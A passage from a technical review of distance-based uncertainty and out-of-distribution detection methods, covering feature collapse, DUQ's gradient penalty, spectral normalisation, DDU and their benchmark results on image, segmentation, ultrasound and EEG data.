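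Layer normalisation at the end of the extractor bounds the distances. Before any learned rescaling, it gives every vector of n features a length of √n. With 512 features the length is 22.6, so two feature vectors can be at most 45.3 apart. That distance may still give a low RBF score, but the score stops falling as αVx + a approaches a fixed direction.

### Why training discards information

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the problem with two input variables, x₁ and x₂, each with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random errors, so the most accurate classifier ignores x₂. The test input (1, 1000) lies about a thousand standard deviations from the training data, but an extractor that keeps only x₁ gives it the same features as (1, 0).

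Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ means. If the variables are medical measurements, the classifier should flag a value of 1,000, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

A distance-based loss can make the problem worse, because it pulls all the examples of a class towards one point. Suppose the features are (x₁, x₂) and the layer uses DUQ's score with σ = 0.1, without class matrices. The variation in x₂ then adds 25 on average to the loss for the correct class. Dropping x₂ removes this extra loss without lowering accuracy. Class matrices don't prevent this collapse, since they can also set the contribution of x₂ to zero.

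Deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process (GP) on top of a feature extractor, has a similar incentive. A GP predicts from an input's similarity to training examples, often measured by an RBF, and returns to a default prediction far from all of them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traces the collapse to a term in the training objective, the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples. Training lowers this term, and can do so by moving features together.

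For two examples with similarity k, the determinant of the kernel matrix is 1 − k², ignoring the noise term. With an RBF of width 1, the logarithm of this determinant is −0.02 when the features are 2 units apart and −4.6 when they are 0.1 apart. In a two-dimensional experiment with two Gaussian classes, an unconstrained extractor mapped the whole plane onto a line. It mapped one point far from both classes onto the training data.

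### Is the information gone, or does the score miss it?

A detector can also fail because its anomaly score doesn't use signs in the features that the input is unfamiliar. To distinguish this from a problem with the features themselves, Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, trains an "oracle" classifier to tell known from novel classes using only the features, with labelled examples of both. If the oracle succeeds, the features contain the necessary information and the anomaly score needs improvement. If it fails, the features are probably the problem.

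Garrepalli applied the test to several leading methods and concluded that both the features and the scores needed improvement. The oracle is useful only for diagnosis, because a real detector has no examples of the novel classes.

A classifier could in principle discard almost all of its input, since naming one of ten classes takes at most four bits and a CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576. But ordinary softmax networks keep far more information than they need. Kamoi and Kobayashi, for example, detected images of house numbers as unfamiliar using feature directions that were nearly useless for classification. Collapse is therefore usually partial, and whether an unfamiliar input can be detected depends on which differences the network keeps.

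### Penalising a flat score

DUQ's remedy is a gradient penalty. During training, it measures how fast the sum of the class scores changes with the input x and adds

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_k s_k‖² − 1)²

to the loss, where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided because it grows when the gradient is longer than 1 and also when it is shorter. A one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_k s_k‖² − 1), discourages only steep changes. A network that gives every input the same features satisfies it perfectly.

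Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUQ with no penalty, a one-sided penalty and a two-sided penalty on two interleaved crescents of points in a plane. Without a penalty, DUQ was confident in some regions far from the data, and the one-sided penalty did not help. The two-sided penalty limited its confidence to regions near the crescents.

Even the two-sided penalty leaves most input directions unconstrained. For a small step ε, the sum of the scores changes by about ∇ₓ(Σ_k s_k) · ε, which is zero if the step is perpendicular to the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input dimensions, so wherever the gradient is nonzero, 3,071 independent directions are perpendicular to it. In the two-variable example, a gradient of (1, 0) satisfies the penalty exactly, but the score still does not change with x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the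 penalty works speculative.

The shape of the RBF may be part of the explanation. Its slope with respect to distance is −(d/σ²)s, which is zero at the centroid. If a training example is exactly on its own centroid and far from the others, the gradient is practically zero and the example incurs the full penalty λ. The penalty therefore works against the part of the loss that pulls every example of a class to the same point. This conflict could also explain why a strong penalty reduces accuracy somewhat.

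The researchers tried two other penalties, one on the gradients of the features themselves and one on the gradients of each score separately, using random projections to keep the computation manageable. The results were good on the crescents but unsatisfactory on larger datasets. They also tried reversible networks, which cannot discard information, but could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from them on larger datasets.

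### What the penalty did for DUQ

When DUQ was trained on CIFAR-10 and had to distinguish its images from images of house numbers, the penalty raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. It also reduced the standard deviation of the AUROC between runs from 0.032 to 0.013. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906, so the RBF layer without the penalty did worse on average than the layer it replaced. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10's varied classes make training more likely to collapse different images onto one centroid.

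The penalty mattered much less for a network trained on FashionMNIST. The table shows its results with letters and digits as unfamiliar inputs.

| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy | AUROC, letters | AUROC, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
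| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

A small penalty raised the AUROC for digits by 0.007, which is no more than the variation between runs. At λ = 0.5, the value used for CIFAR-10, the AUROC for digits was 0.016 lower than with no penalty, while the AUROC for letters was still slightly higher. The best penalty strength therefore depends on which inputs the detector will receive, and these are usually unknown.

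For CIFAR-10, the researchers chose λ by checking how well the score separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation data, which required no unfamiliar images. Choosing λ by accuracy would work poorly, because accuracy tends to be highest with no penalty.

### Residual blocks that cannot cancel their input

A different remedy limits how much each layer can change the distances between inputs. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a method called SNGP, which also replaces the linear output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

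The method relies on residual blocks, which add a learned change g(x) to their input:

h(x) = x + g(x).

Suppose g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α. For two inputs that are a distance Δ apart, the two values of g then differ by at most αΔ. Adding g can therefore increase the distance by at most αΔ or reduce it by at most αΔ, so

(1 − α)Δ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)Δ.

If α is below 1, the block maps different inputs to different outputs. A function with positive lower and upper bounds on how much it scales distances is called bi-Lipschitz. The condition α < 1 is necessary because at α = 1 the block could learn g(x) = −x and map every input to zero.

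Spectral normalisation enforces the limit. A weight matrix W can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, which the method estimates after each training step. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold c, the method multiplies W by c divided by the estimate. For example, if W scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, its largest singular value is 3. With c = 0.9, the factors become 0.9 and 0.15. ReLU units never increase distances, so a block with one such layer has α ≤ 0.9.

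The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the bounds multiply across blocks. With L blocks, the lower bound is (1 − α)^L and the upper bound is (1 + α)^L. For twelve blocks and α = 0.5, the network could shrink a distance to 0.02% of its original size or stretch it 130-fold and still satisfy both bounds.

Liu and colleagues also explain why DUQ's gradient penalty may suit residual networks poorly. If a block computes x + g(x), a penalty that holds the block's gradient at 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block just returns its input. Spectral normalisation also takes less computation, because it does not need gradients of gradients. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that spectral normalisation is faster and trains more stably. The method is still used, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) to prevent feature collapse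 under a GP.

### Why the guarantee does not cover image classifiers

In their image experiments, Liu and colleagues set the limit c to 6 because smaller limits on convolutional layers hurt accuracy. With c above 1, α can reach or exceed 1, so the lower bound is no longer guaranteed. They also apply layer normalisation to the features before the output layer, which can bring distant feature vectors together even if every earlier block preserves distances.

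Batch normalisation can undo the limit too. It divides each feature by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale, so a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1 gets stretched tenfold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) found stretch factors of up to about 12 in trained residual networks, with 95% of them above 1. They therefore extended spectral normalisation to batch normalisation layers.

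A more basic obstacle is that image classifiers reduce the number of dimensions. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz. Their argument also gives a way to find distant inputs with nearly the same features. A network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features has at least 2,432 independent directions at each input that leave the features unchanged to first order. By taking many tiny steps along such directions and recomputing them after each step, one can move far from an image while barely changing its features.

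The theorem does not rule out preserving distances between realistic images, which occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. Smith and colleagues partially explain how a network could do this. Convolutional networks shrink an image by keeping, for example, every second pixel. A row of alternating black and white pixels then becomes all black or all white, while a broad change from dark to light survives. The researchers prove that a residual block with α < 1 cannot erase coarse differences between two images, provided those differences outweigh the fine ones.

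The result extends to a whole network only if the same condition holds at every intermediate layer, which they could not prove. Like the original guarantee, the extension also requires α < 1, so it does not cover networks trained with c = 6.

### Does spectral normalisation help anyway?

Liu and colleagues tested the GP output layer and spectral normalisation separately and together. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over ten runs. This is another measure of detection, and a perfect score is 1.

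| Output layer | Spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Linear | Yes | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| GP | No | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| GP | Yes | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, the two changes helped only when combined. One would expect this if a distance-based output layer needs features that preserve distances. Because c was 6, though, the theory does not explain the gain.

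The results on chatbot requests are even harder to explain by distances being preserved throughout the network, because the researchers normalised only one layer near the end of a pretrained language model. Adding this normalisation to the GP layer raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported requests from 0.941 to 0.969.

The 2021 study by van Amersfoort and colleagues reports a larger effect. When the task was to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, spectral normalisation and residual connections raised the AUROC of one deep kernel method from 0.498, no better than guessing, to 0.959, and that of another from 0.876 to 0.958. But the networks without the constraint used a different architecture, VGG-19, which has no residual connections and was about two points less accurate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of spectral normalisation from that of the architecture.

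### The case against preserving pixel distances

If these constraints work by preserving distances, their strength should have a predictable effect. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on handwritten digits at many constraint strengths, then measured how well the uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions on rotated digits.

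For DUQ, stronger penalties went with worse results on this measure (correlation −0.83). For two methods that use spectral normalisation, the correlations had opposite signs (0.58 and −0.30). In the supplement, the relationship for OOD detection is similarly weak.

Postels and colleagues chose DUQ's penalty strength for their experiments on digits and clothing by minimizing validation loss on familiar data, and the best value was zero. This is limited evidence against the penalty, because preserving unneeded information brings no benefit on familiar data. The correlations do not depend on this choice of penalty strength.

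They suspect the problem lies in the distance itself. Spectral normalisation controls Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images means comparing them pixel by pixel. If a 32 × 32 colour image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel switches every value between 0 and 1. This gives the largest possible distance, 55. Erasing a strip of 16 pixels from an image of an 8 can turn it into a 3, but gives a distance of at most 6.9.

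Liu and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the upper bound makes features ignore meaningless pixel changes while the lower bound keeps them sensitive to meaningful ones. But neither bound distinguishes meaningful changes from meaningless ones, so only the training labels can do that. If both bounds were close to 1, distances between features would nearly match pixel distances, which are a poor basis for classifying images. Loose bounds allow both useful features and collapse.

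Other methods try to keep information about the input without preserving distances. One adds a decoder that must reconstruct the image from the features. In tests by Postels and colleagues, this method was the only one of the four whose results clearly improved with stronger regularisation (correlation 0.76).

### Pulling features towards class centres

A recent experiment took the opposite approach, using center loss to encourage features to cluster. Center loss adds the squared distance between an example's features and its class centre to the usual classification loss. It often improves accuracy, and it might help a distance-based detector because tight classes leave more empty space where an outlier can be noticed.

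In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, however, Ray (2026) found that center loss made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined Mahalanobis distances on unit-length features with two other scores. The unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, CIFAR-100 images from unrelated classes, and random noise. Center loss raised accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

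The difference is small, and it is hard to interpret because the small network that combined the scores was trained on 5,000 of the house-number images, though none from the test. This gives the method an unfair advantage over the paper's baselines, which were not trained on any such images. It matters less for the comparison with and without center loss, but the result still applies to a detector trained with examples of one kind of unfamiliar input.

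Ray attributes the harm to narrower gaps between classes and a distorted covariance matrix. Tighter clustering alone should not affect a Mahalanobis score, because if every deviation from a centroid halves, the variances fall to a quarter and the squared Mahalanobis distances stay the same. Detection suffers only if unfamiliar inputs move towards the centroids by a larger factor than familiar ones, or if the extractor loses the directions that distinguished the two. DUQ's result without its gradient penalty fits this explanation, because its loss also pulls each class towards one point.

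### Weak familiar features instead of distant ones

Collapse may occur even if the network discards nothing it has learned to represent. According to the familiarity hypothesis, which resembles Pearce and colleagues' explanation of short feature vectors, a new kind of object activates a classifier's features weakly because it contains few of the patterns they detect. The network has no detector for what makes the object new, so that novelty doesn't move its features far away from the centroids. Garrepalli recounts a version of this argument for detectors that use the largest logit, which would then respond to missing familiar patterns, not to novelty.

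Suppose a network has three features that respond to wheels, wings and fur. The centroids for cars, birds and dogs are (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5).

| Image | Features | Distance to nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar | (1, 1, 1) | 4.24 |
| Blank wall | (0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Car, mostly hidden | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Car with a guitar beside it | (5, 1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Tractor, not a training class | (4, 0, 0) | 1 |

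If a new object, such as a guitar, can activate the detectors only weakly, its features stay near the origin and can be at most about 5 units from the nearest centroid, however strange it looks. A distance-based layer can still reject the guitar if the training classes are compact. With σ = 1, the guitar's best RBF score is about 0.0001. But the layer would also reject a mostly hidden car, and it might fail to reject a guitar beside a fully visible car. The largest feature value separates the guitar from a typical car just as well, so a linear layer could detect the guitar without measuring distances.

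The evidence for this account is mixed. Pearce and colleagues and Kang and colleagues observed short feature vectors, which fit the account, and Macêdo and colleagues reported similar distances to all the centroids, which also fit. But Müller and Hein often found long feature vectors for natural unfamiliar images, so weak activation cannot explain every case.

The tractor illustrates a different failure, in which a new class strongly activates the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confuse new classes with very similar known ones, with high confidence. A distance-based layer does not help here, because the features are close to a centroid. Small deliberate changes to an input can also move its features towards a centroid and defeat a distance-based detector.

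## Do the distances predict when the classifier is wrong?

Even if a network maps unfamiliar inputs far from the centroids, a large distance shows only that an input is unusual. The classifier may still label that input correctly, and it may mislabel an ordinary one. A score can therefore do well at detecting inputs from another source but badly at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be correct, or the reverse.

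### Near but ambiguous, far but correct

Suppose two equally common classes have centroids at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both features have variance 1 within each class. Only the first feature helps tell the classes apart. If its value is t, the chance that the input belongs to the class at (1, 0) is 1 / (1 + exp(−2t)), as in the earlier two-class example.

| Features | Squared distance to nearest centroid | Chance that the prediction is correct |
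|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 88.1% |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.81 | 55.0% |
| (3, 6) | 40 | 99.8% |

The prediction at (0.1, 0) is little better than chance, even though about two-thirds of training examples lie farther from their own centroid than this point does from the nearest one. At (3, 6) the prediction is almost certainly correct, but only about two examples in a billion lie that far from their own centroid.

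That last figure assumes that the features relate to the classes in the same way far from the data as near it. If the input at (3, 6) belongs to a new class, the prediction is certain to be wrong. The distance is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one applies.

### Why a distance is not a probability

An RBF score depends on the width σ, so it can't be read as a probability of being correct, even though it lies between 0 and 1. For instance, doubling σ after training raises a score of 0.135 to 0.607 without changing any predictions.

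DUQ's loss pushes its scores towards the class frequencies, but only on data like its training data. Even on such data, DUQ can be less well calibrated than a softmax network. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) measured calibration errors on CIFAR-10 test images of 1.55 percentage points for DUQ and 0.85 for a softmax network.

A squared Mahalanobis distance m can be any number from zero upwards. If the Gaussian model is right, we can convert m into the chance that a familiar example lies at least that far from its centroid. With two features this chance is exp(−m/2), which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ at (3, 6). This probability measures how unusual the input is. It is different from the chance that the prediction is correct, which was 99.8% at the same point.

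To turn a distance into a probability that the classifier is correct, we need held-out examples with labels. One method is isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the distance shrinks. Suppose we split held-out predictions into four equal groups, from farthest to nearest, and find accuracies of 60%, 75%, 71% and 90%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into one group at 73%. A new input then gets the accuracy of the group its distance falls in.

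If distance predicts errors poorly, all the groups have similar accuracy, and every input gets roughly the classifier's average accuracy. The curve also has no data beyond the largest held-out distance. In the example, it would give 60% to every input beyond that distance.

Covering inputs from other sources takes two more numbers. If q is the chance that an input comes from the familiar source, the probability of a correct prediction is

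q × (accuracy if familiar) + (1 − q) × (accuracy if unfamiliar).

Suppose the probability q that this input is familiar is 0.7, and the classifier's accuracy is 0.95 on familiar inputs like this one and 0 on new classes. The probability that its prediction is correct is then 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. But q depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and what they look like, which the training data don't show.

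### DDU: one score for each kind of uncertainty

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the method that Mukhoti and colleagues propose, uses distances only to judge whether an input is familiar. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which are meant to limit feature collapse.
2. Run the training data through the network once more. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class k, with its own mean μ_k and its own covariance matrix S_k, and record the class's share π_k of the training data.
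3. For a new input, compute the feature density q(f) = Σ_k π_k N(f; μ_k, S_k), where N is the Gaussian density, and the softmax entropy H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.
4. If the density is below a threshold taken from the training data, treat the input as OOD. Otherwise, treat it as ambiguous if the entropy is high and as a confident prediction if the entropy is low.

The log density of class k is −½m_k − ½ log det S_k plus a constant, where m_k is the squared Mahalanobis distance computed with that class's own covariance matrix S_k. The determinant term lowers the peak for classes that spread over a larger volume. Separate matrices caused a problem earlier because they produce class probabilities that tend to 1 far from the data. DDU avoids this by taking its class probabilities from the softmax layer. From the class densities, it uses only their total, which falls to zero in every direction.

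A separate covariance matrix for each class needs more data than a single shared one. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the 640 features of the largest network in the CIFAR experiments, so each class's matrix needs a correction, such as shrinkage, before it can be inverted.

Mukhoti and colleagues show that the Gaussians that best fit the features need not give the best class probabilities, and illustrate this with three classes and 4% label noise. A simpler case has two clusters of features at −5 and +5, each with variance 1, where 4% of the labels in each cluster are wrong. A prediction at −5 should therefore have a confidence of 0.96. The mislabelled examples pull the fitted class means in to −4.6 and +4.6 and raise the variance to 4.84. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of 0.9999 at −5, which hardly reflects the label noise, whereas a softmax layer trained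 on the same labels gives about 0.96.

Softmax entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the average entropy of its members plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose this total is 0.6 for two inputs, but the disagreement term is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The members' average entropy is then 0.1 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so at least one member has lower softmax entropy on the first input, even though the members disagree more there.

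### What DDU achieved

Mukhoti and colleagues tested these separate uses of softmax entropy and density on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and artificial ones that blend two digits, with pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values on clothing varied too widely to identify those images as OOD. Density separated clothing from digits in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but not in two older architectures. It did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones.

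The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD images with a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| DDU density | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

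DDU matched the ensemble with a single network and beat DUQ on every test. The margins were smaller on other architectures. With a ResNet-50, for instance, DDU scored 0.948 on house numbers and softmax entropy scored 0.938. On ImageNet-O, a set of difficult OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, DDU scored only 0.594 with a ResNet-50, though it still beat softmax entropy (0.507) and an ensemble of three (0.555).

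The separation mattered most in active learning, where the task is to choose which examples to label. Mukhoti and colleagues used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy never got past 50%, presumably because it kept selecting digits that no label could clarify. DUQ also did much worse than DDU. Its single score is equally low for an example halfway between two centroids and for one far from all of them.

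That advantage depends on the data. On the five-class dataset in the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a plain network with random choice reached an average accuracy of 0.875. DDU reached 0.693 when choosing by density and 0.839 when choosing by total uncertainty.

### The test on corrupted images and driving scenes

OOD detection can be good even when the classifier's predictions are wrong, so Postels and colleagues tested whether such scores rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. For images, they used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to the usual test images at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, and accuracy falls as the corruption gets worse.

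They also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, on two datasets of street scenes. Cityscapes-C contains corrupted photographs. CARLA-C comes from a driving simulator, and for it they trained the network on midday scenes and tested it on scenes with a setting sun and increasing rain.

Most of these scores are not probabilities, so the study could not compare them directly with accuracy and used two measures of ranking instead. The first is an AUROC for errors, the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. The second, rAULC, sorts predictions from most to least certain, tracks accuracy as more of them are included, and scales the result so that random order scores 0 and perfect order scores 1. For example, if the sorted predictions are right, wrong, right and wrong, in that order, the AUROC is 0.75 and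 the rAULC is 0.57.

The table includes Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions with random units switched off, and SNGP, which has a Gaussian-process output layer.

| Score | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, rAULC | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | Cityscapes-C, AUROC | CARLA-C, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
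| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – | – |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU's density was the worst at ranking errors in every column, and on CARLA-C it did worse than guessing. DUQ came close to softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C but did not converge on CIFAR-100 or on the street scenes. Postels and colleagues attribute the failures to its running centroids, which become very noisy with 100 classes and few examples of each. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100 either.

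According to Postels and colleagues, the density results are poor because features also carry information that has no bearing on whether the prediction is correct. For instance, a darker sky may move the features of every pixel in a scene without making the road any harder to recognise.

### How far does this count against DDU?

All the DDU figures in that table use only the density, although DDU relies on softmax entropy to detect ambiguous inputs. Many errors on mildly corrupted images are probably ordinary confusions between similar classes, which the density isn't designed to detect. The DDU network was about as accurate on clean images as the plain softmax network (88.4% against 88.2%), so its entropy would probably have ranked errors about as well as the plain network's, with an AUROC near 0.78. That would be a much better result for DDU, but still well below the ensemble's 0.850.

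The defence is only partial, because DDU's rule checks density first and treats any low-density prediction as unreliable. This makes sense for new classes, where every prediction is wrong. Under a change of weather or light, many predictions remain correct, so rejecting those with low density helps only if they are wrong more often, which was not the case on CARLA-C. Part of that failure may come from adapting DDU to segmentation, since the researchers computed densities on a coarse grid and interpolated them to single pixels. Segmentation errors often occur at the edges of objects, where interpolation blurs the score most.

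Hofman and colleagues tested DDU using softmax entropy to rank errors and density to detect OOD inputs, as DDU specifies. For errors, they rejected the classifier's least certain predictions and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. Better ranking can raise this average only slightly when the classifier is already accurate. A classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 0.950 with random rejection and 0.999 with perfect rejection.

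| Method | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, errors | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

When DDU used softmax entropy to predict errors, it did at least as well as the plain network, as expected, since both have softmax layers. The test images weren't corrupted, so these results don't show how DDU would do on shifted data. DDU's density was also much worse than the softmax network at detecting near OOD images on ImageNet. Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU and DUQ in the top tier for OOD detection with little computation, which DDU's CIFAR-10 results support better than the rest of this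 table does.

### Medical images and a classifier that has never seen a dog

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found that the best score for detecting a changed scanner was not the best for picking out doubtful cases to send to a doctor. They applied eight uncertainty methods, including DUQ and DDU, to fetal ultrasound. Some networks learned to recognise the body part shown in an image, and others learned to recognise the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group.

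Uncertainty from the scanner networks was best at detecting images from another hospital or from cheaper equipment. But it was generally worse than uncertainty from the body-part networks for deciding which body-part predictions to withhold. A network can recognise scanners without learning which body parts look alike, so a detector can be very good at identifying images from a new source and still predict errors poorly. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit its use, with OOD detection for monitoring equipment and error ranking for referrals.

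Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither distance nor class uncertainty measures whether an input is OOD. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. The network mislabels every dog, since it has no dog class, so the distance failed to detect these errors as well as the unfamiliar inputs. Adding softmax confidence is unlikely to help here, since the logits come from the same features.

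In the same study, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on ImageNet models by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD images themselves, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

### Combining familiarity with confidence

Two scores can still be better than one if they fail on different inputs. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested this on recordings of brain activity. Their classifier labelled two-second segments as normal or abnormal. To create OOD data, they altered the test recordings to mimic mistakes that can happen in a clinic, such as using the wrong sampling rate, reference electrode or filter.

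The Mahalanobis score detected some of these changes fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.851 for one change of reference electrode, but its AUROC was at most 0.654 for the wrong sampling rate. When a filter removed the slow waves below 8 Hz, the AUROC fell to 0.285, and to 0.153 on a second dataset, so the filtered recordings usually scored as closer to the training data than the originals. The filter removes much of the signal, which may shorten the feature vectors and bring them closer to the centroids, as happened with black images.

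Softmax confidence was mostly near chance at detecting altered recordings. It predicted errors better, except at the very highest confidence, where accuracy dropped again. The best OOD detector was SITN, a separate generative model trained on the recordings without labels. It detected recordings with the wrong sampling rate with an AUROC of up to 0.989, but its scores were poor at predicting which familiar segments the classifier would get wrong.

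Bomatter and Gouk therefore combined SITN with softmax confidence. They set SITN to reject about 1% of familiar segments. They also used isotonic regression to turn softmax confidence into a probability of being correct, and rejected predictions with a probability below 60%. The table shows the share of segments that each rule kept and the classifier's accuracy on them. In the mixed data, half the segments had the wrong sampling rate.

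| Rule | Familiar data, kept | Familiar data, accuracy | Mixed data, kept | Mixed data, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN only | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax confidence only | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Without rejection, accuracy on the altered half must have been about 54.5%, barely above chance for two classes. Softmax confidence kept most of the altered segments, while SITN removed nearly all of them. Used together, the two methods gave the same accuracy on mixed data as on familiar data, but they rejected more than half the mixed segments.

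Like DDU's, this rule uses one score for familiarity and another for ambiguity, but it does not compute familiarity from the classifier's features. With the Mahalanobis score in place of SITN, the rule would probably have accepted many of the altered segments, since that score's AUROC on the same change was 0.654.
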